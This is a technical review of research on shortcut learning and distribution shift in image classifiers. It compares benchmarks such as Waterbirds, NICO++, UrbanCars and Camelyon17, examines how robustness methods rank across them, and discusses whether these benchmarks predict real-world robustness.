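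For real pictures, nobody has a list of the relevant features. Ye and colleagues therefore train a network to tell training pictures from test pictures, then estimate the two integrals from the features it learned. In a version of the coloured-digit example, the method estimated a correlation shift of 0.67 and, when the test digits were blue, a diversity shift of 0.93. The table shows estimates for some well-known datasets, including NICO (the predecessor of NICO++) and Camelyon17 (the WILDS collection of tissue slides).

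| Dataset | What changes in the test data | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | Link between colour and label | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO | Link between setting and object | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic style | 0.06 | 0.21 |
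| ImageNetV2 | Repeated data collection | 0.01 | 0.49 |

The first five rows fit what we know about the datasets, with the planted shortcut at the opposite end from the new cameras and hospitals. But some of the numbers are hard to believe. The estimate for Camelyon17 exceeds the maximum of 1 and has a standard error of 0.80. The estimated diversity shift for ImageNet-R is almost zero, although artistic renditions should be rare in ImageNet. ImageNetV2 was a careful repeat of the original collection, yet its estimated shift is nearly as large as that of Coloured MNIST. ImageNetV2 has only ten pictures per class, so estimates of how features relate to each class are probably poor.

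Shortcuts can be harmful even when correlation shift is low. A network that recognises an animal partly by the scenery around one camera will lose that cue at a new location, even if the new scenery has no misleading link to any animal.

### Do the rankings of methods differ?

Ye and colleagues ran 16 methods, including ERM, on four datasets with mostly diversity shift and three with mostly correlation shift. On each dataset, a method got +1 if it scored above ERM by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it scored below by more than that, and 0 otherwise. No method had a positive total on both kinds of shift. Three methods had positive totals under diversity shift and negative totals under correlation shift. Group DRO and VREx, a relative of IRM, each totaled −1 under diversity shift and +1 under correlation shift.

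These totals make the two methods look better at dealing with shortcuts than they are. Under correlation shift, each method's only point came from Coloured MNIST, and both were level with ERM on the photographs of CelebA and NICO. The scoring also doesn't account for the size of a difference. MMD, one of the methods that scored higher than ERM under diversity shift, has a lower average accuracy than ERM on those datasets (69.7% against 70.5%), because it loses 4.3 percentage points on Terra Incognita and gains at most half a percentage point on any other dataset.

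The accuracies themselves are more informative:

| Method | Coloured MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% | 42.6% | 94.7% |
| IRM | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% | 42.0% | 95.0% |
| VREx | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% | 40.7% | 94.1% |
| Group DRO | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% | 36.8% | 95.2% |

IRM doubled ERM's accuracy on Coloured MNIST, but it did worse than ERM on CelebA, and the difference between them on NICO was within the margin of error. CelebA and NICO matter most here because both consist of real photographs with a shortcut that stops working. Success on a planted shortcut should have carried over to these datasets if it carries over to any.

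Ye and colleagues don't report correlations between datasets, but these can be calculated from their tables. Across all 16 methods, the Spearman correlation between accuracy on Coloured MNIST and accuracy on another dataset is −0.13 for NICO, −0.16 for CelebA, −0.16 for Terra Incognita and −0.24 for Camelyon17. With so few methods, a correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so all four are compatible with no relationship. The correlations are weak partly because accuracy varies much less between methods on these four datasets than on Coloured MNIST, where it varies by more than 35 points. On Camelyon17, 15 of the 16 methods scored between 93.5% and 95.5%, and much of their order is probably noise.

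Differences in metric and grouping may explain why group DRO's result on CelebA looks inconsistent with that of Sagawa and colleagues, who used it to more than double worst-group accuracy there. Ye and colleagues report average accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from each combination of hair colour and gender. They used the two training sets as groups, and most blond people in both sets are women. Sagawa and colleagues used the combinations of hair colour and gender as groups. A practitioner who has labels for the cue can therefore expect more from group DRO than these comparisons suggest.

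Ye and colleagues also tested ERM and three other methods on ImageNetV2, where ERM had the highest accuracy, 32.4%. This result adds little evidence because a standard ResNet-50 scores about 63% on the same images, and they did not test IRM or group DRO.

### Gains from pretraining and augmentation

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about progress over ERM. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods, but their broader list includes network architectures, ordinary data augmentation and ImageNet pretraining as well as specialised methods such as IRM.

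They used four synthetic datasets of simple shapes and objects and two real ones, Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs from WILDS. In each they picked a label and a second attribute, such as the hospital, and controlled which combinations went into training. This let them create three kinds of shift on the same pictures:

- *Spurious correlation*: the attribute goes with the label in nearly all the training data.
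- *Low-data drift*: some values of the attribute are rare in training.
- *Unseen data shift*: some values are missing from training.

In their framework, the test data contain all combinations equally often. The first shift plants a shortcut without editing any pictures, much as NICO++ does. The last shift resembles a hospital adopting a model trained elsewhere.

The best method depended on the shift. Learned augmentation did best under spurious correlation. It uses a second network (a CycleGAN) to redraw each training picture with a different value of the attribute, for example a tissue slide as another hospital would have stained it. If the redrawing works, the new pictures supply the combinations that the training data lack. Pretraining on ImageNet did best under low-data drift. Pretraining and standard augmentation (such as random crops and flips) were the most consistent under unseen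 data shift.

Most of these results are averages over six datasets, four of them synthetic. The results for individual datasets give less support for choosing a method using synthetic data. Under unseen data shift, pretraining performed best on the synthetic datasets but not on either real one. The best methods on Camelyon17 were augmentation and DANN, which trains features that don't reveal the domain, while the best on the wildlife photographs were a vision transformer and a plain fully connected network. Random colour changes were essential on two of the synthetic datasets but harmful on Camelyon17, where colour presumably helps to identify tumour tissue.

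Wiles and colleagues found that the specialised methods gave limited gains, rarely much better than ordinary augmentation. The improvements they saw came mainly from pretraining and augmentation, and DomainBed's ERM baseline already uses both. They therefore only partly disagree with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, since both studies find that methods designed to ignore the domain add little to pretraining and augmentation.

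### More than one shortcut

Waterbirds and Coloured MNIST each contain one planted cue, but a photograph may contain several. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) tested how suppressing one cue affects a model's reliance on the others.

The UrbanCars dataset has 8,000 training pictures, each showing a car pasted onto a background with a second object beside it. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. The background (an alley or a forest road) and the object (a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the type of car in 95% of pictures, independently of each other. So both cues match in 90.25% of the pictures, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%, which is 20 pictures.

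Li and colleagues define three gaps, each equal to accuracy on part of the test set minus ID accuracy. The background gap uses pictures in which only the background is wrong for the car, the object gap uses pictures in which only the object is wrong, and the combined gap uses pictures in which both are wrong. A gap of zero means that the misleading cues don't lower accuracy.

| Method | Cue labels used in training | ID accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
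|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both cues | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background only | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object only | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| EIIL, one epoch | None | 95.5% | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, two epochs | None | 95.5% | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

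When both cues are wrong, ERM's accuracy is 28.4%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The combined gap is much larger than the sum of the two single-cue gaps, because a network can still use one cue when only the other is wrong.

Group DRO with background labels cut the background gap by almost three-quarters but more than doubled the object gap. With object labels, it reduced the object gap and increased the background gap. A likely reason is that, after the backgrounds are balanced, the object beside the car still matches the label 95% of the time and is easier to recognise than the difference between two kinds of car. Group DRO with background labels would have looked clearly successful on a benchmark that planted only the background shortcut.

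EIIL is designed to work without cue labels. It trains an ordinary network briefly, uses that network's predictions to guess the groups, and then applies group DRO. The result depended on how long the first network was trained. After one pass through the data (an epoch), its predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%, so EIIL mainly suppressed the background. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%, and EIIL mainly suppressed the object.

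Li and colleagues' method, Last Layer Ensemble, reduced all the gaps. It trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered picture, such as cars with swapped backgrounds, and learns how much weight to give each layer for a new picture. It doesn't need cue labels, but users have to know which shortcuts exist and how to edit them.

More recent work still uses planted data. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports 94.1% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars for its own method with a hand-made list, against 20.0% for ERM. In the paper's run of EIIL, the background gap was −7.2, against −8.3 for ERM, and the object gap was −10.1 for both. EIIL helped little but made neither shortcut worse, so the trade-off between shortcuts isn't a fixed property of the method and may depend on how researchers tune it.

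### A shortcut that nobody planted

Li and colleagues found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training pictures of the class "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because they came from the websites of carton factories. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has one. Li and colleagues made a test set, ImageNet-W, by adding a transparent watermark to every validation picture. A ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. The test pictures are edited, but the networks learned the cue from ordinary web photographs, so this kind of failure can arise without a planted correlation.

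Li and colleagues also used ImageNet-W to look for the same trade-off between natural shortcuts. They retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 with various methods and measured its reliance on watermarks, backgrounds and texture. The watermark gap is the change in overall accuracy on ImageNet-W, and the carton gap is the rise in accuracy on cartons. The background gap comes from ImageNet-9, and the last column gives the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-R's artistic renditions. JTT, like EIIL, first trains an ordinary network briefly, then gives extra weight to the pictures it got wrong.

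| Method | Watermark gap | Carton gap | Background gap | ImageNet-R gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −25.4 | +30 | −5.2 | −56.2 |
| Added watermarks | −5.8 | +14 | −5.3 | −56.2 |
| Altered textures | −25.9 | +36 | −5.7 | −53.2 |
| Altered backgrounds | −25.0 | +36 | −4.7 | −54.5 |
| JTT | −26.4 | +32 | −5.6 | −56.3 |
| EIIL | −33.5 | +24 | −6.4 | −61.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −6.2 | +10 | −3.8 | −54.9 |

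Li and colleagues see the same trade-off on ImageNet, where altering textures or backgrounds increased the carton gap from 30 to 36 points. They suggest that both alterations leave the watermark visible and that style transfer can even make it stand out. But ImageNet's validation set has only 50 pictures per class, so a six-point increase amounts to three pictures of cartons. Most of the other increases are also small, so the trade-off is much better established on UrbanCars than on ImageNet.

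The last column directly compares planted and natural data. On UrbanCars, the one-epoch versions of JTT and EIIL cut the combined gap from 69.2 points to 40.1 and 44.9, respectively. On ImageNet-R, JTT left the drop in accuracy unchanged and EIIL increased it by about five points. The ImageNet test may be unfair to these methods because they could change only the last layer, whereas on UrbanCars they trained the whole network. When Li and colleagues applied the same restriction to Last Layer Ensemble on UrbanCars, the combined gap grew from 5.9 points to 43.3.

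## Why do shortcut benchmarks rank the same methods differently?

Methods for stopping a classifier from using a shortcut rank differently depending on the benchmark. Bell and colleagues documented these differences and proposed choosing a method by its results on the benchmark where the shortcut matters about as much as it does in the new data. They make a good case that the rankings differ, but there is little evidence that choosing a method this way works.

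### The same methods on Waterbirds and NICO++

Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets of pictures, text and medical records for SubpopBench (*Change is Hard*, 2023). Bell and colleagues began with these results and correlated the methods' worst-group accuracies on each pair of datasets. Waterbirds scores correlated only mildly with CelebA scores, and negatively with NICO++ scores. For example, deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains an ordinary network, then retrains the last layer on validation data with equal numbers of examples from every group. It was the best method on Waterbirds, with 91.0%, but second to last on NICO++, with 23.7%.

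The evidence for this reversal is weak. The correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ results, calculated from the published tables, is −0.15 across the 19 methods listed and +0.18 without DFR. With so few methods, both figures are compatible with no relationship.

The result also depends on whether the methods had group labels. The scores come from runs in which they did, and in which Yang and colleagues used the test data to pick each method's settings. When the team withheld the group labels, DFR came first on both datasets, and the correlation was 0.39 with DFR and −0.12 without it. It is safer to conclude that the rankings on Waterbirds and NICO++ are almost unrelated than that one reverses the other.

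NICO++ is also a noisy test in this form. It has 360 combinations of object and context, each with at most about 50 test pictures, and a method's score is its accuracy on the worst combination. An accuracy of 40% on 50 pictures has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, yet 16 of the 19 methods lie within 6.6 points of each other. Testing all methods on the same pictures removes some of this error from the comparison. But some combinations must have fewer than 50 pictures, because several methods score exactly 33.3%, which is impossible with 50.

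Waterbirds and NICO++ also pose different problems. Yang and colleagues measured how much the cue reveals about the label on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). Waterbirds scored 0.67 and NICO++ 0.04. NICO++ is difficult because some combinations of cue and label are rare in training and others are missing. Retraining the last layer on balanced data, as DFR does, raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets where a shortcut was the main problem, but lowered accuracy by 0.4 points where the main problem was unfamiliar test data. This fits the earlier distinction between correlation shift and diversity shift.

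Still, two datasets that both contain a shortcut can rank methods differently. One of the SubpopBench datasets combines chest X-rays from two hospitals' collections so that 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one and 90% of the healthy patients from the other. Across the 17 methods that Yang and colleagues ran without group labels, the correlation between scores on these X-rays and scores on Waterbirds was only 0.16. For example, giving extra weight to the rarer label scored 61.4% on the X-rays, within half a point of the best method, but 71.9% on Waterbirds, where DFR scored 89.0%.

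### Three requirements for a benchmark

When benchmarks rank methods differently, researchers often average over all of them. Bell and colleagues object that some benchmarks may not measure shortcut mitigation at all, and they set three requirements for a benchmark that does.

*ERM failure* requires ordinary training to do much worse on some groups than on others, since otherwise there is nothing to mitigate. Bell and colleagues measure this with the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracy across groups. *Discriminative power* requires the benchmark to give different methods different scores, which they measure with the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods. *Convergent validity* means that a benchmark should agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

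The last requirement needs a definition of similarity. Yang and colleagues' scale is a version of mutual information, a standard measure of how closely a cue $A$ and a label $Y$ go together:

$$I(Y;A)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid A).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty (entropy) about the label, and $H(Y\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the cue is known. Both depend only on the number of pictures in each group. Replacing every background in Waterbirds with random noise, while keeping the "water" and "land" annotations, would not change the mutual information, even though no network could use the background any more. Covering the birds with noise instead would make networks depend more on the background, but the mutual information would still be the same. Bell and colleagues therefore wanted a measure that also reflects how easily a network learns the cue and how easily it learns the real features.

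### Deriving K

Their measure, $K$, compares two copies of the same network. One has ordinary ERM training. The other has the same training except that each picture $i$ gets a weight of

$$w_i=\frac{N}{N_{a_i,y_i}},$$

where $N$ is the size of the training set and $N_{a_i,y_i}$ is the number of training pictures with the same cue and label. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land has a weight of 85.6, while each of the 3,498 landbirds on land has a weight of 1.4. Every group then has the same total weight. In the weighted data, each background appears equally often with each type of bird, so using the background no longer reduces the training error.

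$K$ is the logarithm of a ratio of likelihoods. The likelihoods are the probabilities that the reweighted model (RW) and the ERM model give to the correct labels of the worst test group:

$$K=\log\frac{P(Y^{\text{worst}}\mid X^{\text{worst}},M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y^{\text{worst}}\mid X^{\text{worst}},M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

The published values of $K$ are small, which suggests that they are averages over pictures rather than totals. For an invented example, suppose the ERM model assigns probability 0.20 to the correct label for a picture of a waterbird on land, and the reweighted model assigns it 0.75. The natural logarithm of 0.75/0.20 is 1.32, which happens to equal the published value for Waterbirds. If the network can't detect the cue, neither model can use it, so $K$ should be close to 0 however strong the correlation is.

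Bell and colleagues checked this on altered versions of the datasets:

- Strengthening the correlation between cue and label raised $K$ on both Waterbirds and CelebA.
- Adding noise to the backgrounds of Waterbirds lowered it, as did replacing them with plain grey.
- Adding noise to the birds raised it.
- Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, had the same $K$ as the original.
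- A set of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, where a simple classifier could not tell the continent from the picture, had a $K$ of only 0.22.

Replacing the reweighted model with one trained using group DRO gave almost the same values of $K$ across all these datasets ($r = 0.97$). Randomly changing the cue labels made $K$ worse at detecting the shortcut, so $K$ depends on accurate labels.

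The table compares $K$ with Yang and colleagues' measure, normalised mutual information, for the image datasets. CheXpert contains chest X-rays, and the cue is the patient's race and gender. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors.

| Benchmark | K | Normalised mutual information | Standard deviation of ERM accuracy across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 0.11 | 23.6 |
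| CheXpert | 1.35 | below 0.001 | 31.5 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 0.67 | 12.7 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.80 | not reported | 35.7 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 0.13 | 9.8 |
| ImageNet backgrounds | −0.01 | no cue labels | 0.7 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 0.04 | 11.1 |

Bell and colleagues tested convergent validity using $K$ as the measure of similarity. For each benchmark, they plotted its correlation with every other benchmark against the difference in $K$ and fitted a line. For Waterbirds, the correlation fell by 0.41 for each unit of difference in $K$. The drop was 0.34 for CelebA, 0.24 for Coloured MNIST and 0.03 for ImageNet backgrounds, which failed all three requirements. The animals and plants failed on convergent validity, as did MultiNLI, a text dataset originally made for another purpose.

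### What K measures besides shortcuts

CheXpert is a problem for this interpretation of $K$. Its $K$ is slightly higher than that of Waterbirds, but race and gender barely predict the label, so a model can hardly use them as a shortcut. A more likely explanation is that about 90% of its scans share one of the two labels. Weighting the groups equally also weights the labels equally, which helps patients with the rarer label. $K$ therefore seems to combine the effects of shortcuts and rare labels. A rare label may also partly explain CelebA's high $K$, because only about 15% of its pictures show blond hair.

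The value for ImageNet backgrounds is misleading for a different reason. SubpopBench has no background labels for this dataset, so its groups are the nine classes, which have equal numbers of training pictures. Since the formula then gives every picture the same weight, the "reweighted" model is another ERM model and $K$ has to be close to 0. Xiao and colleagues found that a wrong background lowered the accuracy of networks trained on these nine classes by 13 to 22 points, so the shortcut exists, but a test that only compares classes can't detect it.

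The test of convergent validity is also partly circular. $K$ measures how much reweighting helps the worst group, and several of the compared methods reweight or resample the groups or, like group DRO, do something close to it. Reweighting helps by a similar amount on benchmarks with similar values of $K$, so those benchmarks would tend to rank these methods alike even if $K$ had nothing to do with shortcuts. Also, with about ten benchmarks in total, each fitted line has only a few points.

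### Choosing a method from the closest benchmark

Bell and colleagues tested whether $K$ helps to choose a method. They treated each dataset in turn as new data and compared three ways of choosing. The first picked group DRO, the method with the best average over all benchmarks. The second averaged only over the benchmarks that met the requirements and picked ReSample, which draws equally from every group. The third picked the winner on whichever of these valid benchmarks had the $K$ closest to that of the new data. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of each choice.

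| New data | Average over all | Average over valid | Closest K | Closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% | CheXpert |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% | Citybirds |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% | Waterbirds |
| Coloured MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% | Waterbirds |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% | Coloured MNIST |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% | MetaShift |
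| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% | Citybirds |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% | NICO++ |

Using the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++. But its average over all eight was 71.8%, compared with 71.5% for using the average over all benchmarks and 72.3% for using the average over valid ones. The closest benchmark would have had the highest average without MetaShift. For that dataset, the closest valid benchmark was Coloured MNIST, which is not very close (0.18 against 0.80), and using it gave a result 7.7 points lower than ReSample's.

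The best method on one benchmark may not be the best on another, even when the two match almost perfectly. Citybirds has the same birds, group sizes and $K$ as Waterbirds, but the method that won on Waterbirds did worse on Citybirds than group DRO, the method chosen by averaging over all the benchmarks.

Dollar Street, the test closest to a real application, contains photographs of household objects from around the world. Bell and colleagues sorted them into 42 classes and used geographic regions as the groups. Earlier work had found that vision models do worse on pictures from non-Western regions. Choosing by $K$ gained 0.6 points over the usual average, but the published comparison gives no margin of error.

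The choice of method was also fragile. On NICO++, the closest benchmark, focal loss did best. This method reduces the weight of examples the network already classifies well. In the SubpopBench results with group labels, it had tied for fourth-worst of the 19 methods on NICO++. One difference is that Bell and colleagues chose each method's settings on validation data, while Yang and colleagues used the test data. If such a change can move a method from near the bottom to the top, a gain of 0.6 points could easily be luck.

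Dollar Street also has a low $K$. Bell and colleagues take this to mean that shortcuts are not its main difficulty, and they question whether methods designed for shortcuts are the right way to reduce a Western bias in computer vision. We therefore can't tell from this result whether Waterbirds or Coloured MNIST predicts which methods work on real data with a harmful shortcut. The procedure picked NICO++ over both of them, and NICO++ is a set of real photographs in which the cue carries little information about the label.

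$K$ is also awkward to use in practice because it requires cue labels for the training pictures and labelled test pictures from the worst group. Anyone who has these could instead run a few leading methods on their own data and see which works best. This would take more computing but would need no assumption about which benchmarks are similar.

### Learning the choice instead

Jiang and Teney (2024) also observe that no method is best everywhere, but in *OOD-Chameleon* they use a learned rule to choose methods instead of looking for a similar benchmark. They sampled CelebA in different ways to make 720 small tasks that varied in size, in how common each label and each cue was, and in how strongly the labels and cues were associated. They ran five methods on each task, then trained a small network to predict, from a description of the task, which methods would come within 5 points of the best.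 The description includes how easily a network can pick up the cue, which is part of what $K$ is meant to measure.

The small network picked a suitable method for 75.0% of the CelebA tasks it had not seen, while copying the choice from the most similar earlier tasks worked for only 38.6%. Their worst-group errors were much closer, at 47.7% for the network and 49.3% for copying. Using the single best method from the training tasks gave 51.3%, and a perfect choice would have given 44.9%. The copying rule compared tasks by their full descriptions, not by $K$, so this isn't a direct test of Bell and colleagues' procedure. Still, the results suggest that similarity is a useful but crude guide.

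The rule also worked on tasks made from MetaShift, with an error of 39.0%. However, always discarding pictures from the larger groups until all groups were the same size did almost as well (40.1%). Every task was a resampled version of an existing dataset, and Jiang and Teney call tests on real shifts, such as those in WILDS, a crucial next step.

Their results do show one way a planted benchmark could mislead. When they examined the learned rules, ERM and oversampling small groups worked best for mild shifts, while discarding pictures from large groups worked better for severe ones, provided there was enough data. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) finds that correlations of this kind are much weaker and less widespread in real datasets than in the usual benchmarks. On its scale for how widespread they are, the benchmarks score 1, against 0.08 for COCO, a large collection of everyday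 photographs, and 0.15 for COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records. If that holds generally, a benchmark in which 95% of waterbirds appear over water favours methods that are unnecessary for many real datasets.

### Agreement between benchmarks

Convergent validity can't show whether a benchmark predicts performance in deployment, because it only compares benchmarks with each other. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that hardly any AI benchmarks have been properly validated, so a new one can only be compared with others that may be invalid themselves. They compared the rankings of 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. In one analysis, a shared answer and scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared subject did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

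Shortcut benchmarks could also agree for superficial reasons. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds with the same program as Waterbirds, so if the two rank methods alike, their agreement is weak evidence that the ranking holds for other shortcuts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that in many popular benchmarks, the shortcut does not change in a way that would harm a model relying on it. Benchmarks that share this fault could agree perfectly with one another.

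## If shortcuts do harm, why does accuracy on natural shifts still follow a line?

On most natural test sets, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy, and the two rise together along a line after probit rescaling. We would expect the reverse if models differed mainly in how much they used shortcuts. A classifier that recognizes gulls by the water behind them should gain accuracy on data like its training set and lose accuracy on photos of gulls on grass, so the models with the highest in-distribution accuracy would do worst under shift.

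The simplest explanation is that shortcuts rarely do much harm outside benchmarks built to make them harmful. In that case Waterbirds measures a real weakness that seldom matters, and we shouldn't expect it to predict much about robustness to natural shifts. Several researchers reply that shortcuts do cause harm but natural tests don't reveal it. The shortcut may still work in the test data, the plotted models may be too alike, or the average may include both images where the shortcut helps and images where it hurts.

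### The case that harmful shortcuts are rare

*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel et al., 2022) has the best evidence for the simple explanation. The study formed 172 pairs from 36 existing datasets, each with one dataset for training and a shifted one for testing. It fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, starting from nine architectures pretrained on ImageNet. The networks differed in learning rate, training time, image augmentation, amount of training data (sometimes only ten pictures per class), and whether fine-tuning changed the whole network or only its final layer.

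Their plots of OOD against ID accuracy fell into four patterns:

- a rising line, for example from clip art to sketches in DomainNet
- a vertical line, where networks with almost the same high ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, for example from sketches to photographs in PACS
- a flat line near zero, where no network coped with the shift, for example from infographics to quick drawings in DomainNet
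- a shapeless cloud, for example between two camera locations in Terra Incognita

Wenzel and colleagues found that a rising line between ID and OOD accuracy was less typical than earlier work had suggested, but none of the 172 pairs showed a falling line. They saw no sign of more accurate models overfitting to shortcuts, and they conclude that raising ID accuracy is still a good way to raise OOD accuracy.

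They also looked for something that predicts these fine-tuned networks' OOD error better than ID error does. No measurement that needs only one dataset did. Error on synthetically corrupted images, error under adversarial attack and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) added little once they had adjusted for ID error. Accuracy on a different naturally shifted dataset from the same task was a better predictor, and it did add information.

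Shortcuts could still explain the vertical lines, where networks all have ID accuracy near 100% but differ in accuracy under shift. Something other than ID accuracy must account for these differences, and the networks may have learned different cues that work equally well in training. ID accuracy hardly varies in such a plot, so the plot has no falling line and can't show whether relying on shortcuts is harmful.

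### When the shortcut still works

A small invented example shows how models can rely on a shortcut and still follow a rising line. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. A core cue equals $y$ plus random noise, and a shortcut equals $ry$ plus separate noise. Both kinds of noise are normal with standard deviation 1. In the training data $r=1$, so the two cues are equally strong. A model adds the core cue to $w$ times the shortcut and predicts the sign of the total, which gives it an accuracy of

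$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+rw}{\sqrt{1+w^2}}\right).$$

The table shows this accuracy for a model that ignores the shortcut, one that gives it half the weight of the core cue, and one that weights both equally.

| Weight on the shortcut | ID accuracy ($r=1$) | Shortcut keeps 0.8 of its strength | Shortcut keeps 0.5 | Shortcut reverses at half strength ($r=-0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
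| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.8% | 85.6% | 63.8% |

All three models use the core cue in the same way, so they differ in ID accuracy only because of the shortcut. When the shortcut keeps 0.8 of its strength, the models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. The model that ignores the shortcut is the only one whose accuracy does not drop under this shift, but its OOD accuracy is still the lowest. When the shortcut reverses, the models rank in the opposite order on OOD accuracy, and the one that ignores the shortcut does best.

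The shortcut has to weaken a good deal before relying on it is a mistake. The first and last rows show that a weight of 1 becomes worse than a weight of 0 only when $r$ drops below $\sqrt2-1$, or about 0.41. A noisier shortcut can have the same effect without any change in $r$, but the standard deviation of its noise would have to grow from 1 to more than $\sqrt3$, or about 1.73.

Olawale Salaudeen, Nicole Chiou and Sanmi Koyejo derived a condition of this kind in a 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. A dataset is a reliable test only if, in the shifted data, the link between a non-causal cue and the label reverses or the cue's signal becomes weak enough relative to its noise. With Shiny Weng, they developed the argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, which gives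 necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. They prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They call a benchmark misspecified if it fails the conditions, because its shifted data do not penalise models for using the shortcut.

In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), Koyejo describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from images in which many of the patients already had a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after the diagnosis, so a model that relies on it can miss the patients who still need one. But a second hospital's archive would probably also contain many treated patients, so the tube would still predict the label and the model could score well there.

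The team then audited datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most showed accuracy on the line and so failed the conditions, and only a few were well specified. According to Stanford HAI, the team also applied its framework to online comments and found that shortcuts are a concern in text as well. To find better tests, the researchers suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that can suddenly change how a cue relates to a label.

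If they are right, we should reinterpret DomainBed's best-known result, that no specialised method clearly beat ERM. ERM uses every cue that helps in training, and on a misspecified benchmark most of those cues still help at test time. A method that discards a cue that still helps loses accuracy without gaining anything in return.

Whether a test set is "misspecified" depends on what it is used for, though. If the goal is to predict how a model will do at a particular new hospital, and the shortcut works there, then a test set from that hospital gives the right answer. It only misleads people who take a good result as proof that the model doesn't use the shortcut, or who expect the result to hold at other hospitals.

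The argument also limits what we can learn by comparing synthetic and natural scores. A perfect test of shortcut reliance would rank the three models in the table by how little weight they put on the shortcut. That ranking is the opposite of the ranking by OOD accuracy if the shortcut keeps 0.8 of its strength, but the two match if the shortcut reverses. A low or even negative correlation between a shortcut benchmark and a natural test set could therefore mean that the benchmark is poor, or that the shortcut still works in the natural data. To tell these apart, researchers need to know how the shortcut relates to the label in the natural test set.

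### Which models are on the plot

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that falling lines do occur, and that Wenzel and colleagues, like others before them, missed them by comparing models that were too similar. Models with different architectures can still be too similar, because networks trained in the same way often learn to rely on the same cues.

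Their main experiment uses Camelyon17, the WILDS collection of tissue slides in which the test images come from a new hospital. They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the makers of WILDS had trained from different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten new seeds and stopping after one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 ordinary ERM models.

To get more variety, they also trained last layers in sets of 24 with an extra term that pushes the members of a set apart. If $h$ is the list of features that the frozen network computes from a training image and $g_i(h)$ is the top score given by classifier $i$, the training minimises

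$$L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{images}}\ \sum_{i<j}\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h).$$

The gradient $\nabla_h g_i(h)$ measures how much the classifier's score changes with each feature. The product of two classifiers' gradients is large when their scores depend on the same features, so making it small encourages the classifiers to use different ones. Teney and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10 because this gave a wide range of ID accuracies. The procedure produced another 24,000 models.

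Each of the ten frozen networks had its own plot. Among the ERM models, longer training tended to raise ID accuracy slightly and lower OOD accuracy. This pattern was faint because ID accuracy varied so little, and it was clearer for some networks than others. It was obvious among the more varied models. In some plots, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy to a peak and then fell. Later work calls this falling pattern accuracy on the inverse line.

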